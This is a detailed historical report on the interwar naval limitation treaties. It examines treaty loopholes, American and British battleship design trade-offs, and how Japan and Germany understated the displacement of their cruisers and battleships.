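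Ships that navies did not build for fighting were also exempt. Under the 1930 treaty, a fleet auxiliary did not count if it had no armour, torpedoes or means of landing aircraft, carried no more than four guns above 3 inches, and was designed for a speed of no more than 20 knots. A submarine tender could meet these conditions and still have a hull suitable for hangars and lifts. Japan built one, the *Taigei*, with an all-welded hull that saved about 15 percent in weight, according to Brown. The navy had planned it with conversion in mind, and in 1942 it became the carrier *Ryuho*. Two later tenders became the carriers *Zuiho* and *Shoho*.

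The speed condition did some good. Japanese yards had to replace the tenders' diesel engines with turbines, and even then the ships reached only 26 or 28 knots, while American war planners wanted carriers to make 32.5.

The treaties banned peacetime preparations to install "warlike armaments" on merchant ships, except for strengthening decks to take guns. The 1936 text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, allowed this strengthening for guns of up to 6.1 inches. A flight deck is arguably not an armament, and a fast liner was a good candidate for carrier conversion without any preparation. The 1931 article on treaty cruisers assumed that converted liners would join the American carriers in wartime.

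### The London treaty of 1930

The London treaty set totals for the ship types that had none under the 1922 treaty. It divided cruisers into two classes at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches, the calibre of a French gun. France and Italy did not accept the totals, which NavWeaps lists as follows.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
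| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan, which had asked for 70 percent of the American strength, got 60 percent in 8-inch cruisers and 70 percent in the others. The parties also kept part of the yardstick. For each of its last three 8-inch cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers, so for this one purpose the parties had agreed that a ton of 8-inch cruiser was worth about a ton and a half of 6-inch cruiser.

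The treaty did not lower the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers with smaller guns. At a hearing in 1930, the Board asked for a 6-inch cruiser of the full 10,000 tons, with twelve guns, four aircraft and a range of 10,000 nautical miles. This became the *Brooklyn* class, which was eventually given fifteen guns, as was Japan's *Mogami* class. Britain had wanted small cruisers, but it responded with the *Southampton* class, which had twelve guns and displaced about 9,100 tons. The American and Japanese "light" cruisers ended up matching "heavy" cruisers in size and weight, according to Naval Marine Archive's *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions*.

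A limit on calibre restrains a ship less than it seems to, because smaller guns fire faster. The 1931 article estimated that a 6-inch cruiser could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as an 8-inch cruiser with the same number of guns, and would do more damage at any range where its shells could get through the target's armour.

Even so, the tonnage totals forced the United States to choose between bigger cruisers and more of them. It could have fourteen 6-inch cruisers of 10,000 tons or twenty of 7,000. Under the 1922 rules, a bigger cruiser had only cost more money. Admiral William Pratt, the navy's senior officer, wanted some of the smaller cruisers for use against destroyers, but the rest of the Board showed little interest.

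The new carrier definition also left a gap. A flight deck did not by itself make a cruiser a carrier, so the treaty let each navy fit flight decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. The United States could build eight such ships of 10,000 tons each. Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of naval aviation, wanted all eight, while Pratt wanted to build one and test it. A 1931 plan combined nine 6-inch guns with a 350-foot flight deck and a hangar for 24 aircraft. Eight of these ships would have carried 192 aircraft without counting toward the carrier tonnage limit. President Hoover stopped new naval construction in 1932, Moffett died in an airship crash in 1933, and the navy spent its next shipbuilding money on ordinary carriers and cruisers.

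More countries used the exemption for warships of 600 tons or less. Italy, Japan, France and Britain all designed small torpedo boats or patrol vessels to qualify for it.

Japan had withdrawn from the talks by the time of the 1936 treaty, and the remaining parties dropped the limits on fleet totals and kept only those on individual ships. They limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, and carriers to 23,000 tons. They also agreed to build no standard capital ship under 17,500 tons before 1943. Naval Gazing explains that this was to keep anyone from building an old-style treaty cruiser and calling it a capital ship. Under the earlier treaties, such a ship would have counted against the navy's battleship total, but the 1936 treaty had no totals to count it against.

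### Two battleships at 35,000 tons

The 1930 treaty had put off most new battleships until the end of 1936. American designers began work on the *North Carolina* in 1935 and went through 35 sketch designs, according to Naval Gazing. Scheme XVI, the version with twelve 14-inch guns and some of its shells left out of the count, came close to approval. It had a speed of 27 knots and a belt, or side armour, 12.4 inches thick.

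The Board then asked for 30 knots. Gaining the three extra knots meant removing one gun and thinning the belt by 2.3 inches. The thinner belt would protect the ship's side from shells only at 25,000 yards or more. Removing another gun would make it possible to add 3.4 inches of armour and reduce that distance to 18,700 yards. After an admiral lobbied against the faster ship, the navy returned to a design similar to Scheme XVI.

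Britain proposed the 14-inch gun limit, largely to save money. It also doubted that anyone could build a balanced 16-inch battleship, with armour that could stop 16-inch shells, on 35,000 tons at the speed navies now wanted. Under Article 4 of the 1936 treaty, the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five signatories of 1922 had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Nobody expected Japan to accept, but both navies had to settle their designs before they could be sure.

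The Americans planned for both outcomes. Navy General Board's *King George V vs. North Carolina* describes how they arranged the ship so that turrets with three 16-inch guns could replace turrets with four 14-inch guns late in the design, or even during construction, without upsetting the weights. President Franklin Roosevelt hesitated to use the larger guns because of the coming election and a strong peace movement. According to Naval Gazing, the decision to use them came in November 1937. The finished ship had nine 16-inch guns, but its armour was designed to stop 14-inch shells.

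This was lawful, since the ship never carried 16-inch guns while the limit was 14. But the limit did little to constrain a ship whose designers were ready to exceed it as soon as the rule changed. Other governments would not have learned of the preparation from the official notice. The 1936 treaty required navies to report more details than earlier treaties had, including horsepower and designed speed, four months before laying the keel. They had to report the calibre of the guns, but not what else might fit in their place.

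Britain's *King George V* had no such provision. Its designers calculated that leaving room for 16-inch guns would make the ship's armoured centre heavier and push the ship over 35,000 tons, and they refused to thin the armour. A late review added more armour and removed two of the planned twelve 14-inch guns. Britain also could not finish the drawings for 16-inch guns in time, and its factories could make only seven heavy gun mountings a year.

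The British ship had armour that protected it well against 16-inch shells, but neither navy's ship combined such armour with 16-inch guns. Both ships made about 27 to 28 knots. The *King George V* burned 39 percent more fuel when the two types steamed together in 1942, and its short range nearly forced it to give up the pursuit of the *Bismarck* in 1941. The treaty did not count fuel towards a ship's tonnage limit, but a navy still needed efficient engines and space for the oil.

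Article 25, usually called the escalator clause, let a party exceed the treaty's limits if a state outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship above the limits for battleships, carriers or submarines. The party could go only as far as it thought its security required, and it first had to tell the other parties what it intended and why, consult them, and wait three months. Under a simpler version in the 1930 treaty, a party that felt threatened by an outside state's shipbuilding could raise its own total, and the other parties could then raise theirs in proportion.

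The three parties used the clause in 1938 because Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships over 35,000 tons. They agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. They were right to be suspicious, because Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. The clause let them exceed the old limit without breaking the treaty, but it couldn't make up for the time they had lost. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the first American 45,000-ton battleship, the *Iowa*, in 1943.

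Meanwhile the Americans had disproved Britain's forecast about the 16-inch gun. The *South Dakota* class, which followed the *North Carolina*, was a balanced design with 16-inch guns on 35,000 tons.

### Did the limits bind?

Contemporary critics judged the treaties by their cost. The 1931 article argued that the delegates of 1922 had forced a new type of cruiser on the world's navies and raised spending on every other type that had to face it. TIME's *Pratt's Fleet* predicted that the 1930 treaty would enlarge the US Navy, because it permitted 188,500 tons of new cruisers, of which Congress had so far paid for only 70,000. Naval Gazing describes the same effect as a benefit to the navies, because admirals could show their governments an agreed figure to build up to, which protected them from the worst of the cuts that armies suffered in the Depression.

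The design work is hard to explain unless the limits also constrained navies. A navy that could ignore the 35,000-ton limit would not have needed to weigh one gun against 3.4 inches of armour. Britain had wanted 48,000-ton battleships in 1921, but neither it nor the United States laid down a ship that large while the treaties lasted. Naval Gazing argues that the limits restrained even the navies that cheated, because a "10,000-ton" cruiser that actually weighed 12,000 tons was less of a threat than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. That is plausible, but nobody can know what navies would have built during the Depression without the treaties.

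Building to the limit therefore looks like evidence that the treaties constrained what they counted. They limited fighting power less effectively. The *North Carolina* carried as many 16-inch guns as Britain's *Nelson* on the same 35,000 tons and was about four knots faster, though with a thinner belt. The treaties did worst on what they did not count, such as the number of cruisers, and the parties took eight years to fix that. The countries that took the limits seriously were also the most constrained by them. While the United States was building cruisers 900 tons under the limit, Japan was building them well over it.

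## 1924–1937: Japan's understated cruisers

Japanese naval planners believed that the difference between 60 and 70 percent of American strength would decide a war. According to Sadao Asada's *From Washington to London*, an essay based on Japanese naval records, they had wanted 70 percent since 1907. They expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan, and they assumed that an attacker had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. The Americans would be 43 percent stronger if Japan had seven ships to their ten, but 67 percent stronger if it had only six. Tokyo concluded from a stolen or leaked American war plan and other reports that the US Navy also thought it needed a three-to-two advantage.

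In 1922 the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent in capital ships in return for a freeze on American fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. He thought Japan would ruin itself in a building race. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, wept and declared that war with America had begun. The minister died the next year, and the adviser's followers became the dominant group on the Naval General Staff, which planned the navy's operations. At Geneva in 1927 the Japanese delegates worked out a compromise with the British that would have given Japan 68.7 percent in ships other than capital ships, but Tokyo rejected it because it fell short of 70 percent.

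The staff tried to make up the difference in other ways. Kato Kanji drilled the fleet so hard at night that four cruisers collided in August 1927, causing 120 casualties. Another admiral planned to wear down the American fleet with large submarines before the main battle. The navy also wanted each of its ships to be stronger than its foreign counterpart.

The ratio does not fully explain the cruisers, because until 1930 it applied only to capital ships and carriers. Japan could lawfully have built as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could afford, but it chose to put more into each one.

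### Weighing the *Myoko* and the *Takao*

The navy approved the design of its first 10,000-ton cruisers, the *Myoko* class, in August 1923. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that the design was exactly at the treaty limit. Its constructor, Captain Hiraga Yuzuru, had persuaded the staff to accept a shorter range, no torpedoes, and ten 8-inch guns instead of eight. The tubes would have been inside the hull above the engines, where Hiraga thought they would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy.

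After Hiraga's promotion, a more junior officer took over the design. The navy's torpedo specialists had the torpedo tubes restored, and the staff added two anti-aircraft guns. During construction the navy replaced the twin tubes with triple ones and added a deckhouse for the crew. The staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons.

Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers were much heavier than designed. The first to be completed, the *Nachi*, had a trial displacement of 13,338 metric tons, against 11,850 in the original design. Trial displacement was higher than standard displacement because it included two thirds of the fuel and other supplies. *Weapons and Warfare* estimates the standard displacement by raising 10,000 tons in the same proportion, to about 11,250. This is probably too low, because it attributes part of the excess to fuel, which does not get heavier when the hull does.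 If the *Nachi* carried the planned supplies on trial, the whole excess was in the ship itself, and its standard displacement was about 11,460 long tons. The encyclopaedia article *Myōkō-class cruiser* gives 11,633.

| Class (four ships each) | Declared (tons) | Designed (tons) | Actual, as completed (tons) | Actual above declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myoko* | 10,000 | 10,000, then about 10,500 | 11,250 to 11,633 | 12 to 16 percent |
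| *Takao* | 9,850 | About 10,000 | 11,350 | 15 percent |
| *Mogami* | 8,500 | 9,500 | About 11,100 to 11,200 | 30 to 32 percent |

The *Takao* class, completed in 1932, was an improved *Myoko*. The designers saved weight with high-strength steel, aluminium and welding, but also moved the torpedo tubes up to the main deck and put more armour around the magazines. Navypedia's *TAKAO heavy cruisers (1932)* gives a standard displacement of 11,350 tons. Rikukaigun's *Takao class heavy cruisers* gives the official 9,850 tons, almost exactly 10,000 metric tons, but puts the trial displacement at 12,781, nearly 2,800 above the metric figure. Two thirds of the fuel accounts for only about 1,700 tons of that difference, and the other supplies could not have made up the rest. The official figure therefore looks chosen for the treaty.

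The eight ships weighed about 11,000 tons more in total than Japan admitted, roughly the weight of another treaty cruiser. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons of 8-inch cruisers, or 60 percent of the American limit. Adding the hidden weight brings that to about 66 percent, more than halfway from 60 percent to the ratio the navy had wanted. Tonnage is a poor measure of fighting power, but the extra tonnage carried guns and torpedoes.

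The 1922 treaty defined a capital ship partly as a warship of more than 10,000 tons. Read literally, this definition included all eight cruisers, so they should have counted towards Japan's limit of 315,000 tons for capital ships.

Building these cruisers was a violation whatever Japan reported. According to Hansard, the British Prime Minister confirmed in July 1924 that the 1922 treaty did not require Japan to report new cruisers. The 1930 treaty extended the reporting duty to cruisers, requiring each party to give a ship's standard displacement within a month of laying it down and again within a month of completing it. From then on, if Japan gave an untrue figure for a new cruiser, it was making a false declaration to the other parties as well as misleading readers of naval yearbooks.

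### The *Mogami*'s tonnage and its guns

The 1930 treaty also gave Japan a stronger reason to understate weight. Since it limited the total tonnage of each class of cruiser, a navy that declared lower weights for its ships could have more of them.

The *Takao* class had used up Japan's allowance for 8-inch cruisers. Japan could build another 50,955 tons of cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches by the end of 1936, according to Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers*. The staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, which came to 50,900. Japan could have built only five ships of 9,500 tons, or four of 11,200. The staff thus arrived at 8,500 tons by dividing up the allowance, before anyone had shown that such a ship was possible.

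The staff wanted more from the *Mogami* than an 8,500-ton ship could provide. It was to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five turrets, twelve torpedo tubes and a speed of 37 knots, faster than the 10,000-ton cruisers. Its armour had to protect the magazines against 8-inch shells and the machinery against 6.1-inch shells. The designers welded much of the hull to save weight, but by 1931 the design had still reached 9,500 tons. The navy laid the keel that October and declared a displacement of 8,500 tons.

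*Navypedia* lists the *Mogami* at 8,500 tons standard and 13,758 tons fully loaded, a difference of 5,258 tons, but its tanks held only about 2,300 tons of oil. For the *Suzuya*, a sister ship completed later, the site lists 11,200 and 13,881 tons, a difference of 2,681. If the *Mogami* carried the same load, its real standard displacement would have been about 11,080 tons when it entered service in July 1935. It would have exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for any cruiser and used far more of Japan's total tonnage allowance than the navy had declared.

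From the beginning, the staff required that the navy be able to replace the *Mogami*'s triple 6.1-inch turrets quickly with twin 8-inch ones. The treaty classified a cruiser by the guns it carried, and the *Mogami* carried 6.1-inch guns for as long as the treaty applied. Japan exchanged the turrets on all four ships of the class in 1939 and 1940, after the limits had expired, leaving each ship with five fewer but larger guns.

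Japan could lawfully plan to refit the cruisers with 8-inch guns, just as the Americans could lawfully design the *North Carolina* so that its turrets could be changed. Fitting the guns before 1937 would have violated the treaty, because it would have moved the ships into a class where Japan had no tonnage left. The treaty had no rule about the strength of the deck under a turret, though the other parties might reasonably have complained that a ship built for 8-inch guns was in effect an 8-inch cruiser.

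### Plan or accident?

Japan may have planned to exceed the limits, or it may have built overweight ships by accident and then failed to report the excess. The evidence for the *Myoko* class suggests some of both. Weapons and Warfare says that the staff "knowingly exceeded" the limit, since it added equipment to a design that had no weight to spare. That inference is sound if the staff did calculate that the ships would be 500 tons heavier, but the site cites no document for the calculation. Those 500 tons account for only a third of the *Nachi*'s excess, and nobody seems to have planned the other 990.

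The position of the ship's armour also suggests that the excess weight was an accident. It submerged much of the armour belt, leaving only 6 feet above the waterline amidships and a foot at the ends. According to the site, the draught grew by almost 4 feet, though a rough calculation from the ship's length and beam gives closer to 2 feet for an excess of 1,488 tons. Even so, a constructor who secretly intended to build a ship of more than 11,000 tons would have put the belt higher. Japanese destroyers of the period were also much heavier than planned, which points to poor control of weight throughout the navy.

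The *Nachi*'s trial figures showed the navy the ships' true displacement, but it went on describing them as 10,000-ton cruisers. It had begun the *Takao* class in 1927, before those trials, but it completed all four ships in 1932 and kept the official figure of 9,850 tons. It also ran the *Myoko* class's speed trials at 12,350 metric tons, about 1,000 less than the proper trial weight, which improved the results. Even so, only two of the four ships exceeded the designed speed of 35.5 knots.

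The case for deliberate deception is stronger for the *Mogami*. If the design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, the navy knew when it reported the new ship that the 8,500-ton figure was about a thousand tons too low. As with the *Myoko*, some of the later growth to 11,100 tons was probably accidental, since the navy suffered badly from it.

*The Icarus Factor*, an essay in the same collection as Asada's, says that most major violations of the naval treaties came in the 1930s and blames the lack of verification. The *Myoko* class suggests that Japan began exceeding the limits earlier. Japan had gone 12 percent over the limit in the 1920s without penalty, so it had little reason to expect one when it declared the *Mogami*'s displacement.

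### The *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Some of the ships were dangerously weak or top-heavy. Early on 12 March 1934, the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm off Sasebo less than three weeks after its completion, killing about 100 of its crew. The ship displaced 535 tons, within the treaty's exemption for warships of 600 tons or less, but it carried the guns of a destroyer twice its size. The navy had found the first ship of the class unstable during trials and added bulges to the hull.

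The *Tomozuru* capsized because it carried too much weight too high. Fuel and water sit low in the hull and steady a ship, but that night the *Tomozuru* had little of either and a full load of ammunition. The treaties measured displacement in nearly the same condition. A designer who saved counted weight low in the hull and used it for guns above deck could therefore satisfy the counting rule while making the ship more likely to capsize.

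The navy reviewed the stability of its other ships. It lowered the superstructures of all four *Mogami*-class cruisers and removed the hangars planned for their seaplanes. On the last two, still under construction, it also reduced the height between decks and the number of boilers. When the *Mogami* then went on sea trials, the navy found a second fault. The hull was so weak that even a slight sea bent it.

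On 26 September 1935 a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet on manoeuvres about 250 miles east of northern Honshu, killing 54 men. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, a case study from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, reports that the sea broke the bows off two large destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yugiri*. The *Mogami*'s bow shook violently, strange noises came from near its main guns, and existing wrinkles in its plating grew until the main structure began to fail. The typhoon also loosened rivets in the *Myoko* and damaged the carrier *Ryujo*.

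A commission of inquiry began work in October, and a second committee delivered a full report the following April. Shipbuilders everywhere calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high. The fleet had met steeper waves, only about ten times as long as they were high, which the committee found were fairly common in storms near Japan. These waves raised the stress on the destroyers by 45 percent amidships and 69 percent towards the bow, where the designers had thinned the structure to save weight. The destroyers had also become considerably heavier than planned, though they had served for seven years without serious trouble.

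That summer, an officer at Yokosuka had found wrinkles in the plating of the *Murakumo*, another destroyer of the type, and recommended that the navy reconsider sending the others on the manoeuvres. A superior rejected the proposal, fearing it would look like a blunder by the authorities, and the navy strengthened only the *Murakumo*.

Kobayashi traces the weakness partly to the treaties, which limited weight while the navy wanted more fighting power from each ship, and says that Japan's ships "had to mount many guns" at the cost of strength. This is too generous to the naval staff. The treaties made it tempting to trade strength for guns, but they did not prescribe the number of guns. The staff chose it, while the United States, under the same limit, was launching cruisers with about 900 tons to spare. Overloading also made the damage worse, so it is hard to blame the limits alone for ships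 that exceeded them.

The repairs added weight. The navy went back to rivets instead of welds in the parts of the hull most important for its strength. On the *Mogami* class it also reinforced the hull lengthwise and fitted large bulges to improve stability. These changes increased the maximum beam to more than 20 metres and cut the top speed from 37 knots to 35. The *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, completed with these changes in October 1937, displaced 11,200 tons. After their refits and the change of guns, the *Mogami* and *Mikuma* displaced 12,400 tons, 46 percent more than the declared figure. The two *Takao*-class ships that received bulges in 1938 and 1939 reached 12,570 tons by Navypedia's figures and 13,400 by Rikukaigun's.

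The navy finished most of the strengthening by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938. Much of this added weight broke no rule because the treaty limits expired on 31 December 1936, but the excess weight the ships had carried before that date violated the limits.

### What other navies could infer

The published figures for the *Mogami* should have raised doubts. The American *Brooklyn* class carried the same number of guns on about 10,000 tons, and Britain's *Southampton* class carried twelve on 9,100. The *Mogami*'s published displacement was only 8,500 tons, even though it also had twelve torpedo tubes and a higher speed.

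The reasoning in the British paper on machinery weights implies that such a ship must have given up something less visible. Lieutenant-Commander Kenneth Edwards reached a similar conclusion in the Sunday Times in 1938, according to *UNFIT FOR THE SEA?*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Edwards thought Japanese designers had neglected seaworthiness to mount more guns, and cited the *Tomozuru*. He was right about the ships' weakness, but this reasoning can lead an analyst to accept a false weight, because a ship whose displacement is understated will look flimsily built.

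Other observers did not question the *Mogami*'s power. In 1933, Papers Past's *THE NAVAL RACE* warned that Australia's 8-inch cruisers could neither outrun the *Mogami* nor survive its fire. The same year, a London newspaper alleged that Japan was secretly building warships beyond the treaty limits, including submarines assembled from stored parts, according to Papers Past's *MASS PRODUCTION*. The better-documented violation was the excess weight of ships that everyone knew about.

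The American journal Proceedings came closer in July 1937, when it reported trouble on the *Mogami*'s first trials and gave the ship's length, beam and draught as 630, 60 and 18 feet, according to Warships Research (2017), a naval history blog. A fast cruiser's hull fills perhaps 55 percent of the box formed by those three measurements, so the reported dimensions imply a displacement of about 10,700 tons. That estimate could not have proved a violation, because nobody outside Japan knew how much fuel the ship carried when its draught was 18 feet.

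*MOGAMI—SUZUYA—KUMANO*, a recognition manual published by the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence in October 1942, listed the ships at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated". It gave nearly the same length and beam as Proceedings but a mean draught of only 14 feet 9 inches. The same calculation with that draught gives about 8,700 tons, close to the Japanese declaration. The Division had apparently rejected the official weight but kept a draught that fitted it.

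Their estimate was too high for standard displacement, which was about 12,000 to 12,400 tons by then, and too low for full load, which was about 15,000. They also credited the engines with 90,000 horsepower instead of 152,000. Ten months into the war, the Americans had noticed this larger deception but still accepted the smaller one about the *Takao* class. The manual's page on the *ATAGO-TAKAO* (1942) gave 9,850 tons with no estimate beside it, although those two ships were by then at least 28 percent heavier.

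### Japan leaves the treaties

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, when the London treaty's limits also expired. Japan now demanded equality with the United States instead of a ratio of 70 percent. Kato Kanji had argued for equality in 1922, saying that a sovereign state was entitled to a ratio of ten to ten. The Americans refused to consider Japan's demand, and Japan did not sign the treaty of 1936.

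The 60,000-ton *Yamato*, begun in November 1937, was the most extreme case of Japanese secrecy about displacement. No treaty bound Japan by then, so the ship broke no tonnage rule, and Japan's refusal to tell the other powers what it was building was also lawful.

Foreign estimates did not improve with time. In May 1936, eighteen months before Japan laid the keel, a London diarist repeated a rumour of a 55,000-ton battleship with 21-inch guns, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL MONSTER*. The rumour overstated the size of the guns, but the weight was not far off. Later, when construction was well under way, Time reported that Japan's new battleships would be 7,000 to 12,000 tons heavier than the largest American one, which displaced 33,400 tons. This put them at 45,400 tons at most.

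## 1929–1939: Germany's understated battleships and Britain's response

Germany never signed the Washington treaty, but the Treaty of Versailles, imposed by the victors of the First World War in 1919, limited its armoured ships to 10,000 tons. Two agreements with Britain, in 1935 and 1937, replaced this limit with much looser ones. The German navy understated the weight of its big ships under both the Versailles limit and the later ones.

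### Ten thousand tons under Versailles

According to *Tirpitz, Treaties and Transgressions* (Donaldson, 2024), the Treaty of Versailles left Germany six obsolete battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and required it to hand over all its submarines. Germany could replace each battleship after twenty years with a ship of up to 10,000 tons, which the Allies assumed would allow only a slow coast-defence ship like those of the Scandinavian navies. The treaty set no limit on gun calibre, although an Allied control commission could regulate the armament of new ships.

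German designers considered a slow ship with heavy armour and four 15-inch guns, and a 32-knot cruiser with 8-inch guns. The navy chose something in between, with six 11-inch guns and a speed of 26 knots. Diesel engines saved weight and gave the first ship, the *Deutschland*, a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Welding also cut the hull's weight by 15 percent. The British called the three ships of this class "pocket battleships". The ships had much heavier guns than a treaty cruiser, and few battleships were fast enough to catch them.

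When the Allies learned the details, they tried to stop Germany from building the first ship. The German navy offered to give it up if Germany could join the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships, about 24 percent of the British total. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to the Treaty of Versailles. A 10,000-ton ship with 11-inch guns broke no rule, so Germany went ahead.

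The finished ships exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The *Deutschland* displaced 10,600 tons, the *Admiral Scheer* 11,550 and the *Admiral Graf Spee* 12,340. The first ship's 6 percent excess could have been an accident, since its engines and welded hull were both new. But the navy let each later ship grow heavier and declared all three at 10,000 tons.

In January 1936, eight days after Germany completed the *Graf Spee*, Captain Erwin Wassner, the German naval attaché in London, gave the Admiralty the ship's particulars. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German pocket battleship Admiral Graf Spee* (2025) lists them from the German archives as 10,000 tons standard, a waterline length of 181.7 metres, a beam of 21.66 metres and a draught of 5 metres. The length and beam were correct, but the real draught was 5.80 metres.

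Unlike the Washington treaty, the Treaty of Versailles provided for inspectors, but they left the naval base at Kiel in 1925, four years before Germany began building the *Deutschland*. Admiral Erich Raeder, who took command of the German navy in 1928, described their departure at his Nuremberg trial after the Second World War. He said a British officer told the Germans that they "did not say a single word of truth", but had presented their information so skilfully that the commission could accept it (International Military Tribunal, 1948). Raeder may have embellished the story, which supported his argument that nobody had taken these breaches seriously.

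In September 1933, the German navy listed its own breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, along with excuses to give if asked. According to the trial transcript on PHDN, a French history website, the list had 30 entries for material and 14 for organization. One suggested response was "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied," which Raeder said referred to submarine parts.

### The agreements with Britain

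On 18 June 1935 Britain and Germany exchanged notes, reproduced in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1935), that set the German fleet at 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Germany could in principle match Britain's submarine tonnage, but undertook to keep to 45 percent of it. The 35 percent ratio gave Germany 183,750 tons of battleships, since the Washington treaty allowed Britain 525,000 tons.

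The second agreement, signed on 17 July 1937, bound Germany to rules like those of the 1936 London treaty, including the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship, advance notice of new ships and an escalator clause. A government could also depart from the limits if it was at war or its security required it, as long as it notified the other party. Germany could therefore legally build a battleship of more than 35,000 tons, but only if it announced the ship.

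Germany had laid down the *Bismarck*, then known as "F", in July 1936, a year before it accepted the limit on individual ships. Weapons and Warfare reports that Germany told Britain that month that the ship would displace 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet.

### The memorandum of February 1938

The best evidence of the deception is the German navy file that prosecutors at Nuremberg numbered C-23. In a memorandum of 18 February 1938, the navy's high command compared the actual size of its battleships with the size it had reported to Britain. The figures below come from the Nuremberg Trials Project's translation, except for the percentages, which were added for this report.

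| Ship | Length and beam (m) | Actual tons | Notified tons | Actual draught (m) | Notified draught (m) | Actual above notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 226 × 30 | 31,300 | 26,000 | 8.55 | 7.50 | 20 percent |
| "F" (*Bismarck*) | 241 × 36 | 41,700 | 35,000 | 8.69 | 7.90 | 19 percent |
| "H", first option | 254 × 41 | 56,200 | 46,850 | 9.60 | 8.40 | 20 percent |
| "H", second option | 254 × 41 | 56,200 | 45,000 | 9.60 | 8.15 | 25 percent |
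| "H", third option | 254 × 41 | 56,200 | 43,000 | 9.60 | 7.85 | 31 percent |

The first two rows cover four ships, because the *Scharnhorst* had a sister ship, the *Gneisenau*, and the *Bismarck* had the *Tirpitz*. The notified figures for the *Scharnhorst* match those Wassner gave the Admiralty in November 1935, which appear in Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025).

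"H" was the next class of battleship, which Germany had not yet begun building. The true displacement is the same in all three rows, so the navy was choosing among three false figures for one design. Dividing 56,200 by 1.2 gives 46,833, very close to the first option. Someone had apparently applied to the new class the same 20 percent by which the navy was already understating its ships. Each option also has its own matching draught.

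A IV, a section of the high command, thought the false tonnage Germany notified should under no circumstances be larger than what Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish soon, so that nobody could hold Germany "responsible for a race in armaments". The second option for "H" was 45,000 tons, which was also the new limit the other naval powers agreed in June.

Avoiding blame had a practical advantage, since announcing 56,200 tons would have given Britain a reason to build bigger ships. The Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) shows the effect. It reported in December that when Italy joined the London treaty, Britain told the Italian ambassador that it did not intend to build beyond 40,000 tons unless other European countries did. The *Bismarck*, which Germany launched two months later, already exceeded that figure.

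### What the dimensions could reveal

An outsider could check the German figures by comparing the underwater hull with the box around it, as with notifications under the Washington treaty. The share of the box that the hull fills is called the block coefficient, and

displacement = length × beam × draught × block coefficient × density of seawater

Seawater weighs about 1.025 metric tons per cubic metre, and 35,000 long tons are about 35,560 metric tons. For "F", the notified figures imply a coefficient of

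35,560 ÷ (241 × 36 × 7.90 × 1.025) = 0.51

The true figures give

42,370 ÷ (241 × 36 × 8.69 × 1.025) = 0.55

The notified coefficient is low for a battleship. An analyst who assumed 0.55 with the notified dimensions would have got about 38,000 tons, and one who assumed 0.60, which suits a slower and fuller hull, about 41,500. But a slender hull is faster, so a coefficient of 0.51 was not absurd for a fast battleship. The notified coefficients were also lower than the true ones for the *Scharnhorst* (0.51 against 0.54) and the *Graf Spee* (0.50 against 0.54). Because the navy had understated draught and tonnage together, the notified figures always described a rather slim ship.

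The declared length and beam were accurate, so detecting the false tonnage required measuring the draught and finding out how much fuel was aboard. According to NavWeaps, going from standard condition to full load added 7,463 tons to the *Bismarck* and increased its draught by 1.29 metres, or about 5,800 tons per metre. The navy had understated the draught by only 0.79 metres. An observer who read 8.69 metres on the hull could have been looking at the actual ship with empty tanks, or at a ship that really displaced 35,000 tons in standard condition and was carrying about 4,600 tons of fuel.

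The notified figures for "F" contained another inconsistency. The real ship's draught changed by one metre for every 5,800 tons, so removing 6,700 tons would have raised the ship by about 1.15 metres, to a draught of roughly 7.5 metres, but the navy notified 7.90 metres. Only someone with the hull drawings could have noticed this, and the treaties did not require anyone to hand them over.

### Raeder's defence

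At Nuremberg, Raeder did not dispute that the battleships violated the 1937 agreement. His lawyer, Walter Siemers, argued that the violation was technical and had nothing to do with planning a war. Siemers also played down the 35,000-ton limit, claiming that it came from the Panama Canal's dimensions.

Raeder's main explanation was that the ships had grown during planning. Germany could have only a few battleships, so it added many bulkheads to make them very hard to sink. The extra steel made the ships heavier, so they sat deeper in the water. The navy had reported only the original design. Raeder said the growth was unwelcome, because the mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade are shallow and the navy had made the ships broad to keep their draught small. He also blamed inexperience, since neither the navy's designers nor the shipyards had built a heavy warship for many years.

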